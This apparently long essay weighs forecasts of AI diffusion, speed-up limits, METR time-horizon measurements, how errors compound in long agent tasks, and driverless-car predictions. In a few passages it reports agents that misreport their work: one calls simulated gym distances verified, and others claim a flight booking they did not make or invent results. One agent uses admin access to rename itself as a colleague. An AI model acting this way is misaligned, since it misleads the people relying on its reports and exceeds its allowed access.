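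The analogy with factory electrification is weaker on access. A factory owner in 1900 needed a power supply and new motors, and had to write off steam equipment that still worked, whereas an office worker in 2026 can open ChatGPT on a phone she already owns. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that smartphones, search engines and social media are better comparisons, since they took off within years. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. Their guide says that instant release has probably made diffusion slightly faster, and that it feels dramatically faster because people now have to decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it. That seems right about access. But access was only part of the factory owners' problem, and smartphones are a poor guide to how quickly a hospital or a tax office can reorganise.

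AI can also help with its own adoption by writing the software that connects it to a company's records and drafting new procedures, whereas an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory. How much this shortens the delay depends on how much of the delay comes from design work and how much from negotiation, training and waiting for old equipment to wear out. I know of no good estimate for either electricity or AI.

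The 40 years also measure productivity rather than dependence. By the early 1900s, most streetcars in American cities ran on electricity, and a long power cut would have stranded many people, even though factories had barely begun to benefit. By this report's definition, a technology can become central to society well before economists can detect its effect on national output. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about productivity, some essential services could depend on AI much sooner.

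### The weakest link

Suppose AI takes over the tasks that made up 80% of the time a job used to take. Even if it does them instantly, the other 20% takes as long as before, so the whole job can go at most five times as fast.

In general, if AI takes over a share s of the time and does it M times as fast as a person, the job speeds up by 1 ÷ (s/M + 1 − s):

| Share of the time automated | Speed-up if AI is 8 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
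|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.3 | 5 |
| 90% | 4.7 | 10 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 100 |
| 100% | 8 | no limit |

The table supports both sides. When half the work is automated, even a perfect AI only doubles the speed. But each further step toward full automation increases the speed by more than the last, and once people have no work left to do, the limit on speed disappears.

The formula assumes that workers need the same mix of tasks as before, which may not be true. In a note on how much AI speeds up researchers, METR (2026) used a standard economic model, called Cobb-Douglas, in which people can partly substitute one kind of work for another. If coding takes up a share β of researchers' time and AI makes them M times as productive at it, their total output rises by a factor of M to the power β. If they spend half their time on coding and become eight times as productive at it, their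 output rises by a factor of about 2.8 (the square root of 8), compared with 1.8 in the table. The extra output comes from researchers changing what they do, for instance by running many more experiments for each idea because the code for them now takes less time to write. In this model, output has no upper limit as M grows, even if coding takes up only 50% of researchers' time. The fixed limit is more realistic for jobs whose parts cannot replace each other, such as surgery, where better notes can't make up for a shorter operation.

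Economists had a version of this idea long before ChatGPT. Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, concerns quality more than speed. Kremer multiplied together the qualities of the tasks that go into a product, so one bad task spoils good work on all the others. Suppose a consultant's report depends on research of quality 0.8 and judgement of quality 0.5, for a total of 0.4. An AI that makes the research perfect raises the total only to 0.5. But good judgement is now worth more, because raising its quality by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total instead of 0.08.

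Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have since applied the theory to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, partial automation can raise workers' pay because it gives them more time to do their remaining tasks well. The model also implies that automating one task may be unprofitable until the firm can automate several together, so adoption could stay low for a while, as it would under slow diffusion, and then jump.

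### The case that AI will overtake the obstacles

*AI 2027*, by a team led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, came out two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. It tells the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models automate coding and then AI research itself. Each generation of models helps build a better one, and the company soon has superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans.

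*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would do little to hold AI back. Scott Alexander, one of its co-authors, writes that AI companies are the first places that need to adopt AI. They are lightly regulated, have very skilled users, and already work with their newest models. Alexander expects governments and armed forces to adopt it early too. He argues that once the companies have superintelligence, it could help remove the other bottlenecks, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

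This argument depends entirely on reaching full automation, the bottom row of the table, because the slowest essential step limits the whole process. If AI did 90% of AI research and people remained essential for the rest, progress would speed up a good deal, but the pace of the human work would then limit it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues agree, and expect that some part of the research process will always hold back the rest until all of it is automated.

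Many newspapers read the title as a confident prediction for 2027, and then reported that the authors had backed down. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland explain that the reporters had confused two numbers. The most likely single year can be earlier than the median, the date by which they see a 50% chance. When the scenario appeared, both men's medians were already later than 2027. These are their medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks:

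| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced a shift of about a year and a half toward earlier dates, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than expected. The April 2026 entries apply this shift. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027, according to figures that a reader quoted beneath the project's next update. His date had moved later for most of a year and then earlier again, and was almost the same as it had been sixteen months before.

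In that August update, the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. An earlier assessment had put the overall pace at 65%, but the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what *AI 2027* had predicted. This speed-up drives the whole scenario. The project attributes part of the shortfall to having overestimated the speed-up at the starting point, and acknowledges that this is a real way in which events are behind schedule.

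The update also gives a simple formula for when AI could replace every programmer at a leading AI company. Kokotajlo's best guesses are that AI now makes the programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in the spring of 2028. If the speed-up today were only 1.2, the top of the range METR found in one study, full automation would come about a year later. If instead the gain took ten months to double, full automation would come in early 2030.

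The results depend less on today's speed-up than one might expect, but they assume that a large enough speed-up amounts to replacing programmers. One reader objected that a tool that makes programmers 20 times as fast is still worthless without a programmer if it can do nothing by itself. Kokotajlo and his colleagues model automation as a gradual handover of tasks, in which the speed-up grows along with AI's ability to work independently. That may be how it goes, but one can't tell from the speed-up figures alone.

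Their forecasts now also assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown, though they do not want that to happen. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that this was a proposal and not a prediction. So neither date is a forecast of when people will actually hand essential services to AI.

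### The argument over who sets the pace

Alexander's main objection to the diffusion argument is that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most careful users, while the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Courts may still use old formulas to predict reoffending, but lawyers were already using ChatGPT, often without permission, and sometimes citing cases it had made up. He also mentions Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which declared itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025 and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and when it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

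The Grok episode is good evidence that a spectacular failure doesn't make people abandon an AI. It is weaker evidence that they will rely on AI for something important, since a bad answer on X does the reader little harm. The lawyers are a better example, because their errors had consequences and their colleagues still kept using AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that diffusion depends on how long people use AI and for what, not just on whether they have access to it or use it often. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. In medicine, Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for jobs such as transcribing notes, and only about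 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year before. The 76% and 12% figures can't both describe the same behaviour, and differences in the wording of the questions and the choice of doctors probably account for much of the gap.

In the ChatGPT example, use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose between the models automatically. Habit had seemed to be the obstacle, but a change in the product removed it almost at once. Companies may be able to remove some of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in the same way, for every user at once. This clearly wouldn't work for air traffic control, which they say still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century.

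Alexander also rejects the claim that AI must learn slowly from real-world experience. Teenagers learn to drive within months, so learning to drive needn't take decades, and future AI may learn from far fewer examples than today's. This is a fair point about learning, but proving that a driver is safe is a separate problem. Governments license teenagers after a short test because they have a century of experience of how teenagers drive. A new AI has no such record and would have to build one, however quickly it learned to drive.

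*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it objects that slow adoption describes institutions, not the technology they are adopting. It doubts that electricity is a useful precedent at all, because earlier technologies gave people better tools to think and act with, while AI can do the thinking.

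The critic also disputes two of the essay's more specific predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. According to the critic, by spring 2026 language models had passed the median member of the public at forecasting and trailed the best human forecasters by about 20%, a gap that would close by mid-2027 on the Forecasting Research Institute's trend line. The critic's evidence on persuasion is weaker. It comes partly from debates in which GPT-4 usually out-argued people, but changing someone's mind in a debate is different from getting them to act against their own interests. The critic also cites people who died or attempted violence after long conversations with chatbots. These cases are closer to what the prediction describes, but they are hard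 to interpret.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a trained human who uses AI should count as a human, because people have always extended their abilities with tools. The critic replies that this makes their claim true by definition, since any improvement in AI also improves the person using it. In chess, a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone for years after Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, but by about 2013, in the critic's account, the human no longer added anything. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception that depends on speed. Experiments could test whether forecasting or law will go the same way by comparing the AI alone with an expert using the AI.

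### What the two groups agree on

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, lists eleven points of agreement. It grew out of a two-day workshop that July, where they had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

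Most of the first five points depend on the definition of "strong AGI", which both sides use to mean AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything those people do faster and cheaper. Both sides expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with industries gradually handing over tasks as they become convinced that the systems are reliable. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the situation would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think it won't arrive that soon, because they believe that such a system could only develop through long contact with the real world.

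Both groups thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also said none of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. An AI may do well on average but occasionally fail far worse than any person would, for example by getting lost on the website and then reporting that it had made the booking. They expected AI to be reliable enough to be useful where a person can reasonably check the work, but thought it might still not be reliable enough for "high-assurance settings" by 2029.

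This is probably the most important passage either group has written about the counter-scenario. The people best known for predicting imminent superintelligence accept that unreliability could keep AI out of the most demanding work for years. Yet neither group expects it to prevent widespread use, and both think AI will matter at least as much as the internet. They also agree that today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, though this is a recommendation, not a forecast.

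Both groups predicted in their statement that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In May 2026, almost three years before that date, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry. Mathematics is arguably a special case, because a proof is much easier to check than a drug, but both groups were still too cautious about AI's capabilities.

### What would separate the two views

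Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they think society should handle it like other powerful technologies, and they admit that many readers find this almost tautological. The critic takes the word to mean that AI is nothing new in kind. Two people could agree on every forecast for 2035 and still disagree about whether AI is new in kind. The two sides also define "adoption" differently, with one counting users and the other counting hours of use.

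The main factual dispute is whether AI companies can fully automate their own research without first learning from years of use in the wider world. Kokotajlo thinks they can, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it. In their September 2025 guide on AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to AI that improves itself, and that far more research problems stood in the way than they had realised. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* takes a middle position, arguing that AI does speed up its own development but that this won't produce a sudden leap.

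Narayanan and Kapoor say that this is not their main point, because better AI would still meet the same obstacles outside the laboratory. But in a footnote they concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI can improve itself. A good test would be how fast research moves at a company where AI does nearly all of it. If people become the bottleneck at 90% or 95%, the gains should level off roughly as the table suggests. If the gains keep growing as AI takes over the last human tasks, the forecast in *AI 2027* becomes more plausible.

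Even if AI laboratories progress quickly, that would not show how quickly everyone else will adopt their products. A better measure is the delay between AI first doing a job well and organisations routinely relying on it for that job, especially where mistakes can kill someone. Kokotajlo's side should expect this delay to shrink sharply as models improve, while Narayanan and Kapoor should expect it to stay long even for excellent models, because testing, retraining and changing rules take time. New benchmark records and a botched flight booking don't favour either side, since both predicted them.

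## Whether errors add up on long tasks

Both groups thought AI might still fail to book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. That job takes dozens of small steps, and the simplest argument for the counter-scenario is that each step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose an AI agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one mistake ruins the job. It then finishes an n-step job with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it finishes a 10-step job 90% of the time and a 100-step job 37% of the time. Its chance of finishing falls below one half at 69 steps.

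Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in talks in 2023 that errors add up in language models. A model writes one token at a time, and he supposed that each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that such models were doomed. But a single wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof, and by 2026 models were proving results that mathematicians had not.

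The arithmetic is correct, but it holds only if the agent never recovers from a mistake. If the agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from one step in a hundred to one in a thousand, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

The formula also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If 1% of runs go wrong at the first step and stay wrong, while the other 99% never go wrong, the average step still fails 1% of the time, but 99% of runs succeed however long the task is. So the failure rate per step isn't enough to predict how an agent will do on a long task, and researchers have had to measure performance on long tasks directly.

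### How METR measures a long task

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, now METR's best-known measurement. The paper's 170 tasks, mostly in software, take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four file names is a shell script. A typical one-hour task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task is to make a trading simulator run thirty times faster.

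METR paid experienced engineers to attempt the tasks and timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful engineers' times, so a task that one engineer completed in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic test marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rate against the logarithm of the task length. If t is the length of the task, the curve is

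Success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h and b come from the data. When t equals h the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and it is always shorter. Neither figure is the time an agent can keep working. The hours are a person's hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

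OpenAI's o3, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. The best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long but were growing at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues did not think they had enough tasks to measure a 95% horizon with any confidence.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists more recent values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

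| Model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 h (2.7–10.4 h) | 49 min | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 h (3.3–13.6 h) | 66 min | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 h (5.3–60.6 h) | 70 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 h (3.9–11.6 h) | 90 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 h (3.1–12.8 h) | 54 min | 6.3 |
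| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 h (8.5–55.1 h) | 3.1 h | 5.6 |

Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The confidence intervals are wide enough that this reversal could be noise. Still, a company that needs dependable work could rank these models differently from headlines based on the 50% horizon.

The measurements have become less reliable as the models have improved. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, only five of the 228 tasks in the enlarged test are that long.

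The human times are uncertain too. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reruns the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. If the human times were all off in the same direction by as much as one person's time differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

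The engineers were new to each project. When METR had contractors redo jobs from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. An AI with a 12-hour horizon may therefore match only an hour or two of work by someone who knows the project. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic grading, and agents do worse when the work is messier.

METR tried to address some of this on 20 November 2026 with a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. In one task they had to design new tests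 of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Kapoor, of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the result.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from the same month, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's figures for its own staff's research tasks. It argues that between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the extrapolations implied. This is a fair objection to using the chart to forecast how AI will perform in real jobs, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that AI can complete increasingly long software tasks when they are tidy and have a clear right answer.

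### From 50% to 99%

Few organisations would hand over work to a system that fails half the time, unless checking the work takes very little effort. They would want to know the length of task that an agent completes 99% of the time. METR doesn't publish this 99% horizon. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. So people estimate it by extending a curve.

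The simplest curve comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes again measured by how long a person would need. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and the 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of h has a one-half chance of getting through the first h hours, a quarter chance of getting through 2h, and in general

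Success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This explains why an agent with a time horizon of one day can't do two days' work by simply working a second day.

Solving for t gives t = h × log₂(1/p), the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p. For 80%, that is 0.32h. The 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the first version of METR's paper, was 0.25 times its 50% horizon. Ord thought the difference was within the margin of error.

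METR's own curve, the one with the extra parameter b, is called log-logistic. Solving it for t gives t = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b). With b = 0.8, the 80% horizon is 5.7 times shorter than the 50% one, which is in the range that Kwa and colleagues found. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the two curves give these lengths:

| Success rate wanted | Half-life curve | Log-logistic curve, b = 0.8 |
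|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.1 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute | 8 seconds |

The curves agree at 50% by construction. They differ by less than a factor of two at 80%, where there are data, by a factor of more than four at 99%, and by a factor of about eight at 99.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 does have a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but its 80% horizon of 70 minutes is shorter than either curve predicts. A log-logistic curve through these two published values has b of about 0.6 and puts the 99% horizon at roughly 19 seconds. The model's 99% horizon could therefore be ten minutes or less than half a minute, depending on the choice of curve, which the data hardly constrain.

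Nguyen and Fithian's refit of METR's data gives another reason to distrust these figures. They dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with length and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten. Both 99% estimates in the table, 10 minutes and 2.3 minutes, fall inside this flat stretch, where a task's length barely helps predict whether an AI will complete it.

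Leaving these caveats aside, both curves imply a delay rather than a permanent barrier. On the half-life curve, the 50% horizon is 69 times as long as the 99% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. If horizons double every seven months, as in the 2025 paper, AI would reach 99% reliability at any given task length about three and a half years after it reached 50%. At the four-month pace that Newsroom America reports for METR's chart, the wait would be two years. The log-logistic curve with b = 0.8 lengthens these waits to nearly five years and under three. These estimates assume that the 99% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. METR expects it to, because the 50% and 80% trends have been so similar, but nobody has measured whether it does.

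### Does the risk change during a task?

Ord offered his model as a starting point, and he withdrew it in February 2026. By then, other analysts had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, which lets the risk of failure rise or fall during a task, and found that it fell. Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given success so far. A falling hazard rate would be good news for long tasks, because an agent that got through the first hours would be less likely to fail in each minute after that.

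But a falling curve can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of eight hours. The risk of failure stays constant during each task. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds on 50% of the hard ones and 92% of the easy ones, for an average of 71%. If every task had the same constant failure rate, that average would imply about 6% success on eight-hour tasks. The agent actually completes 25%, because it still succeeds on half of the easy ones. Someone who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

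In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that the time-horizon curve alone can't resolve this ambiguity. In his model, each task has its own difficulty and accumulated risk grows with time t as t^k. The risk per minute falls when k is below 1, stays constant when k is 1 and rises when k is above 1. A log-logistic curve with slope b can come from any k of at least b. With b = 0.8, the same curve fits agents whose risk falls slightly during a task, stays constant or rises steeply. More data on single runs can't distinguish these cases, however precise it is.

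Running the same task more than once can show whether the risk of failure is constant during the task. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task of length 2^(1/k) × t. If the risk is constant (k = 1), two runs of a four-hour task carry as much risk as one run of an eight-hour task. An agent with a 12-hour horizon and b = 0.8 completes a four-hour task 71% of the time. It would succeed twice in a row on 58% of such tasks if its risk were constant, 55% if its risk fell during the task with k = 0.8, and 65% if its risk rose with k = 2.

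Zhao applied this to METR's records, and the evidence did not point to a falling risk for any model. It pointed to a rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

His method assumes that separate runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed, that the mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't change with length, and that success rates follow the log-logistic curve. METR's data can't confirm these assumptions. Interpreting k as something that happens during a task also requires assuming that a four-hour task behaves like the first half of an eight-hour one. Otherwise, a high k may only mean that long tasks are harder for AI than their human times suggest. Running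 the same task at several lengths, with repeats, would test this.

Nobody yet knows whether errors build up within a task. Ord's view in 2025 may have been right or too optimistic, but he later changed his mind more than the evidence justified.

### Failures that repeat

Repeated runs also show whether an agent's failures are scattered or concentrated on particular tasks. METR had each agent attempt each task several times, and in 83% of these sets of runs, every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that the figure would have been about 60% if only chance and task length mattered.

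METR's account of GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, shows the pattern clearly. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a similar result from a test of simulated shop assistants, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of the tasks on a single attempt and 25% on all eight attempts. If each attempt had been an independent 61% chance, GPT-4o would have succeeded on all eight only 2% of the time.

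This matters for deployment because a company that knows which jobs an agent fails can give them to people, as with the handwritten invoices. Suppose a consistent agent always succeeds at the same half of a company's jobs, while an erratic one has a 50% chance of succeeding at each job. The company could learn which jobs the consistent agent can do by trying each kind of recurring job a few times, but it would have to keep checking the erratic agent's work.

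The erratic agent is better, however, when a cheap automatic test can check whether an answer is right, because the company can rerun the agent until the test passes. Six attempts would give it a 98% chance of at least one success, while the consistent agent would fail the same jobs every time. A company should therefore worry more about erratic agents in work that has no such test, including most writing and advice.

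Unanimous results on a benchmark don't mean that anyone can predict which jobs will fail. The features that make an agent fail in a software project may be much harder to spot than handwriting. METR also repeats each task with identical instructions, while requests in most offices vary. The 83% figure is evidence that something in the task causes the failures, which must be true before a company can predict them.

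### Where long runs go wrong

The compounding argument depends mainly on the assumption that agents don't recover from their mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed runs and found that agents' ability to recover had changed between models. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed. The later model o1 failed this way in only 2 of 32 cases, although the tasks it failed were harder. Its most common fault was giving up too soon, in 16 cases.

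*Beyond pass@1* is a much larger test of how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Khanal and colleagues wrote 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. They tested ten models with published weights in 23,392 runs. On average, the models completed 76% of the short tasks and 52% of the longest. The three strongest, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, still completed about 80% of the longest. The test included none of the leading closed models, and all ten models are well behind the best AI of late 2026.

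The paper concludes that success falls faster on long tasks than independent errors would predict, but applying its calculation to its published figures for all ten models puts eight of them above the prediction. The calculation treats a long task as four short ones, so a model that completes 76% of short tasks should complete 0.76⁴, or 33%, of long ones. The paper's example is a model that completed 22%, which is one of the two worst cases. DeepSeek V3 was predicted to complete 74% of the long tasks and completed 85%. The result also depends heavily on the factor of four, since many of the long tasks take a person more than four times as long as the short ones.

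Their explanation is that an agent that goes wrong tends to stay wrong. That is probably true, but it can't produce a shortfall against this baseline, because pⁿ already counts a run as failed after a single error. If the same number of errors come in clusters, more runs have none. A shortfall is better evidence that the steps in long tasks are harder, or more numerous, than the baseline assumes.

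If errors add up at all, they add up over the agent's actions, and the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how many actions it needs. A document task that takes a person most of an hour may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same human length may need 15 to 25. When Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for unfinished tasks, software scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document-processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

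Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, which many companies using agents also do. Splitting doesn't help by itself. DeepSeek V3 completed 93% of short tasks, so it would complete four in a row about 74% of the time, compared with the 80% it achieved on the longest tasks without splitting them. The gain comes from checking each piece. If a test caught every failed piece and the agent got one more try with the same chance of success, it would complete all four 98% of the time. The unanimous runs are a reason to doubt that a second try would be as likely to succeed as the first.

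In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues analyzed 95 failed runs by systems in which several AI agents work together, mostly on research questions that need web searches. For each run, they had Claude read the full record, find the earliest error that led to the failure, and trace what happened to it. These errors typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. The most common were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%).

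In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended. The agents acted on it in 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. In one of those 19, an agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances to nearby gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a sign of trouble, they usually changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the trouble, so the same problem came back. None of the 34 responses fully removed the error.

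Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an example from another test. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some software. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer, until the run ended.

The study included only failed runs, so it can show how failures happen but not how often agents recover from mistakes. An agent that noticed and fixed its mistake would usually have succeeded, and its run would have been left out. There are signs that agents do sometimes recover. Human reviewers had earlier marked the decisive error in 88 of the runs, and in 11 of these Claude placed the origin of the failure later in the run. In most of those 11, the agent had repaired the error the humans marked, and a different error caused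 the failure.

The AI annotator is another weakness, since Wang and colleagues had no people check a sample of its work. The step it chose was within one step of the human reviewers' choice in 59% of the runs, which is moderate agreement, and the two sides had framed the question differently. Some of the failures also had nothing to do with errors adding up. Wang and colleagues searched the text of 58 long runs by one of the systems and found that a content filter at the model's provider had cut off the agent in charge in 26 of them. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

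Wang and colleagues also asked what could have prevented each failure. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agent would have started again with the same flaw. A separate judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught 74% of the errors, by Claude's estimate, but nobody has tested this by rerunning the agents with such a judge.

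## Driverless cars

A driver who made two trips a day and completed 99% of them without a crash would crash about every seven weeks. Driving therefore demands far more reliability than anyone has measured in AI agents on long office tasks, and a failure can hurt people who never chose to use the system. In the 2010s, carmakers and technology companies promised driverless cars within a few years, and most missed their dates badly. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has since built a taxi service whose cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do.

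### The forecasts and what became of them

Google started its driverless-car project in 2009. Executives were soon giving dates:

| Who and when | Forecast | Due | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, 2012 | Ordinary people can use driverless cars | 2017 | Waymo gave rides to volunteers near Phoenix, usually with an employee at the wheel |
| Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Tesla made no such drive |
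| Ford, 2016 | Driverless cars in commercial ride-hailing | 2021 | Ford had none, and it and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft's co-founder, 2016 | Driverless cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in big cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise postponed the launch and first charged for driverless rides in 2022 |

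Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has scored predictions about technology every January since 2018. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces twenty forecasts about driverless cars by executives, most of them from around 2017. Of the eighteen that had come due by the end of 2025, none came true on time, and by his count none has come true since.

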